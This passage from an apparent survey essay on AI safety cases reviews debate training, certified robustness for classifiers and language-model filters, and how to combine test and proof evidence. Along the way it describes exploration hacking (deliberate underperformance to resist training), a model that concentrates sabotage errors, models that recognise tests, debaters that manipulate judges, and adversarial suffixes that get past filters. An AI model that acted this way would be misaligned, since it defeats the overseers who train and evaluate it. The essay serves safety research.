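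| Claim | What proof contributes | What measurement or judgement contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Efficient players in equilibrium exist | Further training brings little gain, and nothing suggests the model is holding back |
| In equilibrium, answers are mostly correct | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a complete examination of every argument | Judges are reliable enough, and real arguments are stable |
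| The error share stays low in use | Limits on total harm under continued training, if the first two claims hold | The developer retrains often enough |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation from the error share and the number of errors that serious harm requires | Experts estimate that number, and the datacentre is properly isolated |

The sketch leaves some of the evidence blank, including any evidence that real arguments are stable.

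### Exploration hacking

The first claim can fail if a model doesn't try its best during training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Exploration hacking means avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might know an argument that would expose Alice but never use it. Training would then level off with both players well short of their best, and the developer's graphs would look the same as they would if the players had reached equilibrium.

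In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively, and these models successfully resisted later training in biosecurity and AI research tasks. This shows that selective underperformance can defeat training, but it doesn't show that models develop it on their own.

Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. But Alice and Bob may be copies of the same model, and her reward would also hardly fall if Bob still withheld his best arguments. Another idea is to let a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best, which gives a lower limit on the reward that training should reach. Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in looking for unclaimed reward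 rather than looking for hidden goals directly, because unclaimed reward is easier to define.

### Experiments on training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether ordinary training finds the equilibrium of prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about long texts. After every batch of debates, they trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, treating a stronger model's verdicts as the truth. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

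Neither player learned much. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its initial model. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every probability as close to one half.

Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory. They call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and they list model size and shallow debates among its limitations. They also didn't measure obfuscation. Their result shows that the theorem's incentives weren't enough to train these models, but it is weak evidence about models that can already break down an argument sensibly.

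Google DeepMind had more success with a simpler game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of roughly the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Alice solved a problem, Bob criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third set of runs that rewarded correct answers directly.

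| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but the difference over time matters more. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. Without one, she learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Debate would be most useful where nobody has the answers, and there nobody can tell when to stop training, so a stable result is more valuable than two extra percentage points.

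This experiment supports the premise that training on debate can move a model towards correct answers, even when its judge is weaker. It also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the rules. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won on almost all problems, whether he was right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained on debate will probably manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that similar work by Wells and colleagues also raised accuracy, but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

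The theorems don't include the word limit or the judge's preference for long critiques. The debates had only two or three turns and no chain of subclaims, so they couldn't test whether prover-estimator debate prevents obfuscated arguments.

### Experiments on judges

The second claim depends on judges because the theorem assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that asks a judge about every possible argument and counterargument. A proof can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but whether those answers are true depends partly on the judges. Irving points out that systematic human bias can make the process itself give wrong answers, however well training works.

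Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out in training, but worry about systematic ones. If each judge is right 58% of the time and judges err independently, a majority of 101 judges is right about 95% of the time. Adding more judges doesn't help on questions where most of them make the same mistake.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well people judge debates when they start with false beliefs. They chose ten little-known scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions.

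Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one side left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, or about 100 in each, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of around ten points.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found a smaller gain in the same direction.

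 In that 2025 paper, people judged claims about COVID-19, and debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing one side lowered it by 1.3%.

Both results support the premise that debate helps human judges, but they don't show that the judges are reliable enough. Carro and colleagues' judges chose between two statements and were still wrong in about 42% of cases after a debate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The theorem requires less of its judges in one respect, because they see only a small final subclaim instead of a whole topic. The experiments didn't test whether people are more accurate on such subclaims.

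Developers would probably use AI models to simulate human judges in training, since people are too slow. When Carro and colleagues used weaker models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. The drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. The safety case requires that debate help a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones. They tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged.

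Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a particular judge.

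### Errors in use

For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the model while it is in use. Debates would evaluate every action, and the developer would retrain the model after every k actions, so that it always faces the same incentives as in training. This requires a low-stakes setting, in which the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by k, is small compared with everything at stake.

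If one decision can do harm of at most h, the total harm over T decisions is then roughly at most proportional to

hk√T + hε′T,

where ε′ is the share of errors that remains in equilibrium. The first term covers the time the model needs to adjust to new situations. The second covers errors that debate doesn't catch and that retraining therefore doesn't remove. It grows in proportion to T, so it eventually dominates. In a high-stakes setting, a single error before the next round of training could be a catastrophe, and both the third and the fourth claims fail.

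The fourth claim has to allow for a model that chooses where to make its errors. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error the judge can't detect serves a harmful plan. They argue that sabotaging a research paper would take some minimum number of bad actions, and that the model can't take that many in one run.

Suppose each run consists of 1,000 actions, sabotaging a run takes five errors, and 0.1% of actions are errors, an average of one per run. If errors occur at random, about four runs in 1,000 contain five or more. But a model that places its errors deliberately can make five in each of 200 runs and none in the other 800, which sabotages 200 runs instead of about four at the same 0.1% error rate.

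Resetting the datacentre between runs doesn't prevent this, because the model can follow the same rule in every run, such as making errors only in research on one subject. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors that holds within each run and for each kind of question. If one question in 1,000 concerns a particular subject, a model with an overall error rate of 0.1% could get every question on that subject wrong.

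## Which guarantees hold for a model at its deployed size?

The debate theorems describe an equilibrium, and developers have to find out by experiment whether training has come close enough to it. A certificate, by contrast, applies to one finished system at its deployed size. It guarantees how that system behaves on a stated set of inputs, which can include far more inputs than anyone could test. Agarwal's argument against certifying open-ended behaviour does not rule out such certificates, because the set is limited. How much a certificate protects against attackers depends on how many of the inputs they might send are in the set.

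### Randomised smoothing

Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the classification. The method works with any classifier, however large.

The developer makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the answer. This majority vote is called the smoothed classifier.

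If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a share p_A of the copies. In the worst case, the copies it labels differently are exactly those that lie furthest in the direction of the attacker's shift. A shift of size r then lowers the winning share to

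Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With two labels, the winner keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more labels, and a share of at most p_B for the runner-up, the guarantee holds for every shift smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

For example, if the noise has σ = 0.5 and the winning share is at least 0.99, the runner-up has at most 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R is about 1.16. The size of a shift is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. A shift of size 1 could change one pixel by all 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

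Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a 99.9% lower confidence bound. If all n copies receive the same label, this is again the zero-failure bound, 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81. The certified radius therefore can't exceed 3.81σ, or about 1.9 in the example, even if the classifier gives the same label to every possible image. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

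The certificate thus combines a proof with a finite test. Because the developer draws the noise independently from a known distribution, the test isn't affected by related prompts or a mismatch between testing and use, which both make red-team results hard to extend. The proof then turns an average over random noise into a guarantee for every shift within the radius, including shifts chosen by someone who knows the classifier completely. For each image, there is still a chance of at most 0.1% that the sampling produces a wrong certificate. Cohen and colleagues ran the procedure on 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5.

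| Radius | Images with a correct and certified answer | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Exact verification, which determines whether any harmful shift exists within a given radius, was much less practical. As of 2019, it had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and even those needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn.

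### Erase-and-check

Certificates for prompts usually cover a certain number of added or changed characters or tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads), because text has no equivalent of slightly brightening a pixel. Even a small edit, such as deleting the word "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an attacker who wants harmful instructions from the model doesn't need to hide the edits.

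One common attack appends a string of nonsense to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense called erase-and-check. It runs a filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure blocks the prompt. When an attacker has appended at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the procedure will block it no matter which string of up to d tokens the attacker appends.

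With d = 20, erase-and-check takes only 21 checks, however many 20-token strings an attacker could try. In the experiments, an automated search found 20-token strings that got every harmful test prompt past a filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model. With erase-and-check, the same filter is certain to block all 120 of its harmful test prompts, whatever 20 tokens an attacker appends.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives, the number of versions to check is:

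| Up to 20 added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| at the end | 21 |
| in one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per prompt when they allowed two scattered tokens and 28 seconds when they allowed six. Checking more versions also makes the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With Llama 2 as the filter and 20 tokens allowed at the end, 97% of harmless prompts still passed. Accuracy fell faster when the block of tokens could be anywhere in the prompt, and the researchers tested this case only up to 12 tokens.

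The certificate's guarantee is limited by the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with no added tokens. That accuracy was 92% for Llama 2 on the 520 AdvBench prompts and 100% for the DistilBERT filter on its 120. By the zero-failure bound, 120 detections without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5%. Here too the number comes from a finite test, but this time the developer doesn't control the distribution, because attackers choose their requests. The guarantee covers the worst case over added tokens but only the average over requests. An attacker who finds one of the 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses may not need to add any tokens.

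### Newer certificates for language models

SmoothLLM applies the majority vote to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and checks whether most of the resulting answers are harmful. Its original certificate, stated formally in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models. Attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate never reached zero.

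Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace "always fails" with a measured success rate. In their worked example with Llama 2, attacks succeed at most 5% of the time once six characters have changed, and ten copies are enough to certify that the defence works at least 95% of the time. This guarantee applies to the kind of attack they measured, from an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, so it has the main weakness of a red-team result. The formula also assumes that each attack string succeeds on some copies and fails on others. If the 5% came from one string in 20 that survives any change, voting over more copies would not help.

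*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures for changed tokens, with certified refusal of 92.1% of harmful prompts after any one token change and 73.5% after any five. The defence hides a random 30% of the tokens in each copy of the prompt and takes a majority vote. These certificates don't follow from the paper's proof. An attacker's token stays visible in 70% of the copies, so if the model answers "harmless" whenever it sees that token, the attacker wins the vote by 70 to 30. The proof treats the model as a black box, so it can't rule this out, but the theorem states a weaker condition than the proof needs. Under the correct condition, a defence that hides 90% of the tokens could certify at most six changes, while the paper reports a median of 28. Hiding 90% of the tokens also lowers the model's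 score on a test of general knowledge to 34%, from 68% when 30% are hidden.

Conversations weaken a guarantee further. If every message has a certified 95% chance of leaving the conversation safe, the guarantee for 20 messages is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gets better bounds by sorting conversations into clusters and treating moves between clusters as the risky steps. In one example, the worst message has a certified safety of 90%, which gives a guarantee of 12% over 20 messages. If messages within a cluster are 98% safe and the three moves between clusters are each 70% safe, the guarantee rises to 24%.

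In tests on six models, Liu and colleagues estimated such probabilities from 100 samples per cluster. Even if all 100 are safe, the 95% lower bound for one message is 97%, which gives about 55% over 20 messages. The theorems also require each probability to hold in every safe state of the conversation, and a sample can't establish that. The certificate covers only messages within a few character edits of a reference message, so it doesn't apply to attacks that steer the conversation gradually towards a harmful topic, although measured safety under those attacks was 19 to 30 percentage points above the bounds.

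Some certificates concern a model's outputs. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) bounds the probability that a model with a narrow job, such as customer support, strays outside its subject when an attacker writes the prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's output meets a given constraint. The bounds start at 0 and 1, and the program works through possible outputs, taking the most probable branches first. It adds the probability of each output that meets the constraint to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of each output that violates it from the upper bound. Both bounds are valid even if the program stops early. A model's output probabilities depend on its prompt, so each new prompt needs a new calculation.

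### Verifying a filter's last step

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying a whole language model is still infeasible. Exact methods require too much computation for transformers, the type of network behind these models. Faster methods carry approximate bounds from layer to layer, and the errors build up until the final bound is too loose to be useful.

Kezins and colleagues therefore verify only the last step of a filter. By that step, the filter has turned the prompt into a list of numbers, and it compares a weighted sum of them, the score, with a threshold. The researchers collected these lists for 10,000 toxic prompts and drew boxes around them, with each box setting a lowest and a highest value for every number. The lowest score in a box is easy to calculate exactly, by choosing whichever end of each range lowers the sum. If that score is above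 the threshold, the filter flags every prompt whose list falls in the box.

No arrangement of boxes passed for any of three filters the researchers had trained. One of them, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had caught all 100 harmful prompts in a test, although the researchers had used the same 100 prompts to set its threshold. A failing point in a box may not correspond to any prompt that someone could write. But some of the 10,000 toxic prompts scored far below the thresholds, so a box around all of them was bound to fail. Running the filters on those prompts reveals the same weakness.

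The researchers also fitted Gaussian distributions to the toxic prompts and calculated what share of each distribution the filter would flag. The share was 90% for a filter built on GPT-2, 80% for the Llama filter and 55% for one built on BERT, an older language model. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, so they don't bound what an attacker could achieve. They also don't cover anything that happens before the last step.

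### Guaranteed Safe AI

A guarantee that a filter's verdict won't change is some distance from a guarantee that a system does no harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to certify an AI system's effects on the world, using three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
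- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Engineers already do this for narrow systems, for instance by proving that a drone's controller keeps it inside a safe region. For general AI systems it is a research programme, and the proposal ranks possible versions of each component. World models range from a simulator learned from data, which nobody can inspect, to models that provably follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. The definition also allows an asymptotic guarantee, in which an estimate of the risk converges as computing power grows, but that guarantee alone would not establish anything about a system at its deployed size.

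Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 1,000, this bound is 99% for ten steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. Establishing ε is also difficult, because it again requires bounding a small failure rate from limited observations.

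They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be predicting the world well. This suggests that such models can exist, but not that people could inspect and trust them. A verifier also has to cover everything that could go wrong, whereas a planner needs to predict only one plan that works. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but they are no more likely to be correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still describes world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct.

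The specification may also be wrong. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could forbid only advice that the model believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to tell what the model believes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest starting with limited properties that are easier to define.

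They expect AI to make theorem proving easier, which would make large networks easier to verify, and they point out that a verifier can check a system's outputs instead of the network itself. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) takes the second approach. A controller carries out an action only after a trusted checker has accepted it. If the checker rejects a proposal, the controller uses a repaired action that the checker has accepted. Every action it carries out is therefore feasible under the stated rules, however large or untrustworthy the model that proposed it. The proof assumes that the checker is correct and that an acceptable repair always exists.

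A checker must also reject some acceptable behaviour, which reduces usefulness but not safety. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no single formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases become complex enough.

*Containment Verification* (2026) describes proofs about the software through which a model acts. The proofs can cover rules about defined actions, such as "never delete a file outside this folder", but not a rule such as "never give dangerous advice". The proofs apply to a mathematical description of the software that leaves out timing, hardware faults and leaks of information through side channels. In one experiment, because of a bad specification, the software passed every formal check although nothing was monitoring its safety while it ran. The paper proposes also checking that each safety property applies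 to situations that can actually occur.

A certificate covers only the inputs or changes it specifies, and attackers can use others. In the running example, erase-and-check with d = 20 would block any request the filter recognises, even with an ending of up to 20 tokens added. It would guarantee nothing about an ending of 21 tokens, or about the same request in Welsh if the filter recognises it only in English.

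## What may a developer claim when it has both kinds of evidence?

Tests, theorems and certificates each support a narrow statement about a system. To release the system, a developer has to combine several such statements into an argument that it is safe enough. A safety case is a written version of that argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

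### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones. In the running example, the main claim might be that the filtered model is safe enough to offer to the public for a year. The smaller claims might be that attackers rarely get harmful instructions, that staff notice a break before many people copy it, and that the harm done in the meantime is acceptable.

Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The red team's 3,000 failed attempts are evidence that attackers rarely succeed. The developer must also argue that later attackers will resemble the red team, that the judge recognises harmful answers, and that it will release the version it tested. Feakins and colleagues complain that some safety cases for AI omit this step. One published template gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of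 novel cyberattacks, so readers can't see which assumptions to question.

Writing out the arguments also shows where two pieces of evidence share an assumption. Suppose a developer runs two different tests that rely on the same judge. One unsafe system in ten is unsafe in a way this judge never detects. Each test independently catches 95% of the other unsafe systems, and safe systems always pass. An unsafe system passes the first test 14.5% of the time, so a pass divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 6.9. Passing both tests divides them by only 9.8. If the second test used a separate judge with equally large but unrelated blind spots, passing both would divide the odds by 48. As long as the developer keeps the same judge, further tests cannot divide the odds by more than ten in total.

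Kaur describes a more worrying case of the same limit, in which a model works out that it is being tested and adopts one policy for all tests. Every result then depends on that policy, so together the results can't reveal more about the model's safety than the policy does. Kaur also suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its combined evidence supports. Applying this rule would require a way to add up different kinds of evidence, which Kaur leaves as an open problem.

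### The running example with a theorem added

Suppose a mathematician proves an asymptotic theorem about the developer's filter. The filter belongs to a family with one member for each n, and the developer uses n = 128. If a certain problem is hard, every polynomial-time attacker's chance of getting past the filter is negligible in n. The theorem is imaginary, but it is the kind of result a developer would hope for. Together with the clean test, it justifies roughly this claim:

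> Our red team made 3,000 independent attempts to get harmful instructions from this version of the model and filter, at these settings. Our judge found no successes. With 95% confidence, attempts from the same source succeed at a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. If the problem named in our theorem is hard, every efficient attacker's chance of winning the game defined there becomes negligible as n grows. We do not know whether n = 128 is large enough to stop any particular attacker.

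The test and the theorem need different assumptions before they tell us anything about real use.

| | For the test | For the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Later attempts come from the same source as the red team's | Attackers run in polynomial time and have only the access the game allows |
| Inputs | Requests in use have the same mix as in the test | The game allows everything an attacker can send |
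| Version | Nobody has changed the model, filter or settings | The software matches the filter in the proof |
| Size | No assumption, because the test used n = 128 | n = 128 is large enough |
| Harm | The judge catches every success | The game's winning condition covers every harmful outcome |
| Other | The attempts are independent | The problem is hard |

Some of these assumptions overlap. An attacker might split a harmful request into ten harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. If the judge and the theorem's winning condition both apply to one answer at a time, this attack won't count as a success under either.

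An asymptotic guarantee gives no information about any single size, so a developer can't conclude from the theorem that no efficient attacker can get past the deployed filter.

The clean test also does not confirm that n = 128 is large enough, because the size needed depends on the attacker. The test comes out clean whenever the filter stops this red team, even if a better one could break it.

A third mistake is to combine the two results to claim that the real failure rate must be far below 0.1%. The theorem shows that the rate approaches zero as n grows, but it gives no rate for n = 128, so it cannot lower the test's upper bound of 0.1%. The developer may still expect a lower rate because designs with security proofs have done well in the past, but that is a prior belief, and the developer should defend it in the safety case with that record.

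A concrete bound would be more useful than an asymptotic one. For example, the developer might prove that attacks of a certain kind succeed at most once in a billion attempts at n = 128, and expect four fifths of real attacks to be of that kind. A certificate like erase-and-check could provide this kind of bound for attacks that add at most 20 tokens to a request the filter recognises as harmful.

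If the red team's 3,000 attempts had the same mix as all attacks, with about four fifths covered by the proof, only about 600 were of other kinds. The bound on the success rate of those other kinds is 0.5%, and they make up a fifth of all attacks, so the overall bound is still 0.1%, no lower than without the proof. But if the red team aims all 3,000 attempts at attacks the proof leaves out and none succeeds, the bound on their success rate is 0.1%, and the overall bound falls to 0.02%. The best way to combine a proof with a test is therefore to test what the proof doesn't cover. The calculation depends on the estimate that four fifths of attacks fall under the proof, and attackers who read the proof will avoid that kind.

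### Kaur's table of permitted claims

Kaur tabulates how many clean, independent trials a developer needs before making progressively stronger claims. Each column gives a failure rate the developer considers unacceptable, and the acceptable rate is half that rate.

| Claim after a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
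| The odds that the rate is unacceptable have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The developer in the running example can make every claim in the 1% column. In the 0.1% column, its 3,000 attempts are enough for the first three claims, but exceed the number needed for the third by only five. For 0.01% and below, the developer can state only the upper bound of 0.1%. If the attempts were 25 variants each of 120 templates, they would be equivalent to about 882 independent attempts, and the developer could make no claim in the 0.1% column except the upper bound.

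The rows about odds depend on the convention that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unacceptable one. If acceptable systems never failed, the number of trials needed to divide the odds by ten at 0.1% would fall from 4,602 to 2,302, and the developer would have enough trials. The rows about the upper bound and the 5% chance of passing are safer to quote because they don't depend on this convention.

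If a laboratory runs the 520 AdvBench prompts without a failure, in a category where it worries about a failure rate of 0.01%, Kaur advises it to report that the rate is below one in 174, not just that it saw no harmful outputs.

### What a result needs to state

Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, to be completed for each model and each category of harm. The main ones are:

- the category of harm and the threat model;
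- what counts as one trial, the number of trials and the number of failures;
- how many answers the evaluators sampled per prompt, and how strongly related prompts agree;
- the upper confidence bound, with an adjustment for related prompts;
- how often the same procedure succeeds against a system known to be unsafe, and against an acceptable one;
- how much evidence the developer requires, and the costs that justify this threshold;
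- how well the test inputs match real use, and how the system does against kinds of attack held back from its development;
- the strongest claim in the table that the result supports.

Laboratories already hold the counts these entries require. Kaur says they hold the rest of the data too, but they lack the procedure's success rate against an acceptable system and the match between test inputs and real attacks. A developer could fill in the counts today and mark the other entries as unknown. Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and several of Anthropic's model and system cards. None of the nine gave the information needed to correct for related prompts.

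The template should have separate entries for the attackers' budget and for which safeguards were switched on, but it has neither. Without them, a reader can't tell whether 3,000 failures came from an afternoon's automated run or a year of expert work, or whether the model had its usual filters.

Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule before they test. This stops them from seeing the results first and then choosing the unit of counting that looks best.

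### How much assurance can testing carry?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that testing alone will not be enough for more advanced systems. In 2024 it said it would sketch safety cases for models more capable than any that existed, to complement its empirical evaluations. Its later debate sketch combines a theorem about training with measurements of how well training went. The theorem is useful because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves under test, and a model that recognises tests can make any number of behavioural results look good. The measurements still depend on the model's behaviour, so withheld effort in training is a serious problem for the sketch.

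Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that a theory able to predict whether training will succeed won't arrive in time, so developers should focus on catching and correcting failures. They would audit a model several times during training, using perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods, such as red-teaming, examination of the model's internal representations and monitoring after release. When a check raised a warning, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. By the essay's own account, this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

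Repeating the process until a model passes may select a misaligned model that evades the checks. The essay discusses this risk but doesn't quantify it. Suppose there are six checks, each of which catches 70% of misaligned models, and that aligned models always pass. The table gives the chance that the model that finally passes is misaligned, if training attempts are independent.

| Training attempts that produce an aligned model | Checks fail independently | 5% of misaligned models evade every check |
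|---|---|---|
| one in two | 0.07% | 4.8% |
| one in 100 | 6.7% | 83% |

The method works well if training usually succeeds and the checks have different weaknesses. If either condition fails, the final pass means much less. A long run of failed attempts suggests that training rarely succeeds. According to the essay, excellent checks should survive thousands of rounds, but a handful of rounds could wear out two or three checks.

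Anthropic also proposes to test the checks by having researchers build a misaligned model that tries to get past all of them. If the researchers succeed, the checks need improvement. If the researchers fail, the essay counts this as only indirect evidence of safety, because they didn't build many other possible misaligned models. The same gap between average and best attackers limits a red-team test of a filter.

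Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition that developed safety cases, object to how AI researchers use them. They say most safety cases for advanced AI are arguments, made after development, that the system is safe because nobody can find anything wrong with it. Engineers do test aircraft engines, for instance by simulating collisions with birds, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because test flights don't crash. An engineering safety case begins with a list of hazards early in development and stays in use until the system is retired. Without this, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds, in an appendix to the preprint, that none of the alignment safety-case work it cites, including AISI's debate sketch, has been formally peer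 reviewed.

In the running example, this criticism might lead a developer to start with a list of hazards and remove dangerous material from the model's training data, so that an attacker who beats the filter gains less. The main claim would then depend less on the filter's failure rate. This measure would also need testing. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training by users.

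The criticism applies less to AISI's debate work than to most alignment safety cases, because a theorem about what a training method produces is an argument about development, and the sketch includes continued training after release. An engineer would still find the sketch weak because it considers only one way of training a model and barely covers the company that does the training. AISI's researchers could reply that nobody can predict how a change in training affects a model's behaviour as engineers can predict how a design decision affects an engine's strength. Until someone can, "careful decisions throughout development" is hard to turn into evidence.

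Anthropic's essay accepts that point but still proposes to work by trial and error. It predicts that the understanding of alignment will look more like today's machine learning than like aerospace engineering. Because the plan uses evidence from every stage to change the system, it is in one respect closer to what the engineers want than a single test before release. But it sets no acceptable level of risk. It also leaves experts to judge whether a warning matters, influenced partly by what competitors are doing, whereas an engineer would want that decision written down in advance.

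The essay's main reply to AISI is about time, which is fair because several parts of the debate sketch still lack evidence. AISI's best reply is that the essay itself predicts its two main assumptions will start to fail once models reason much better than people. One useful check, reading a model's written reasoning, has already weakened. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reveals less incriminating information there than its predecessor did.

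The three positions are compatible as research plans, but they differ on what would justify a release today. The engineers' demand seems the easiest to meet, because a developer can write down hazards, assumptions and acceptable rates without waiting for new theory. Doing so wouldn't strengthen the evidence, but it would show how much of the case depends on it.

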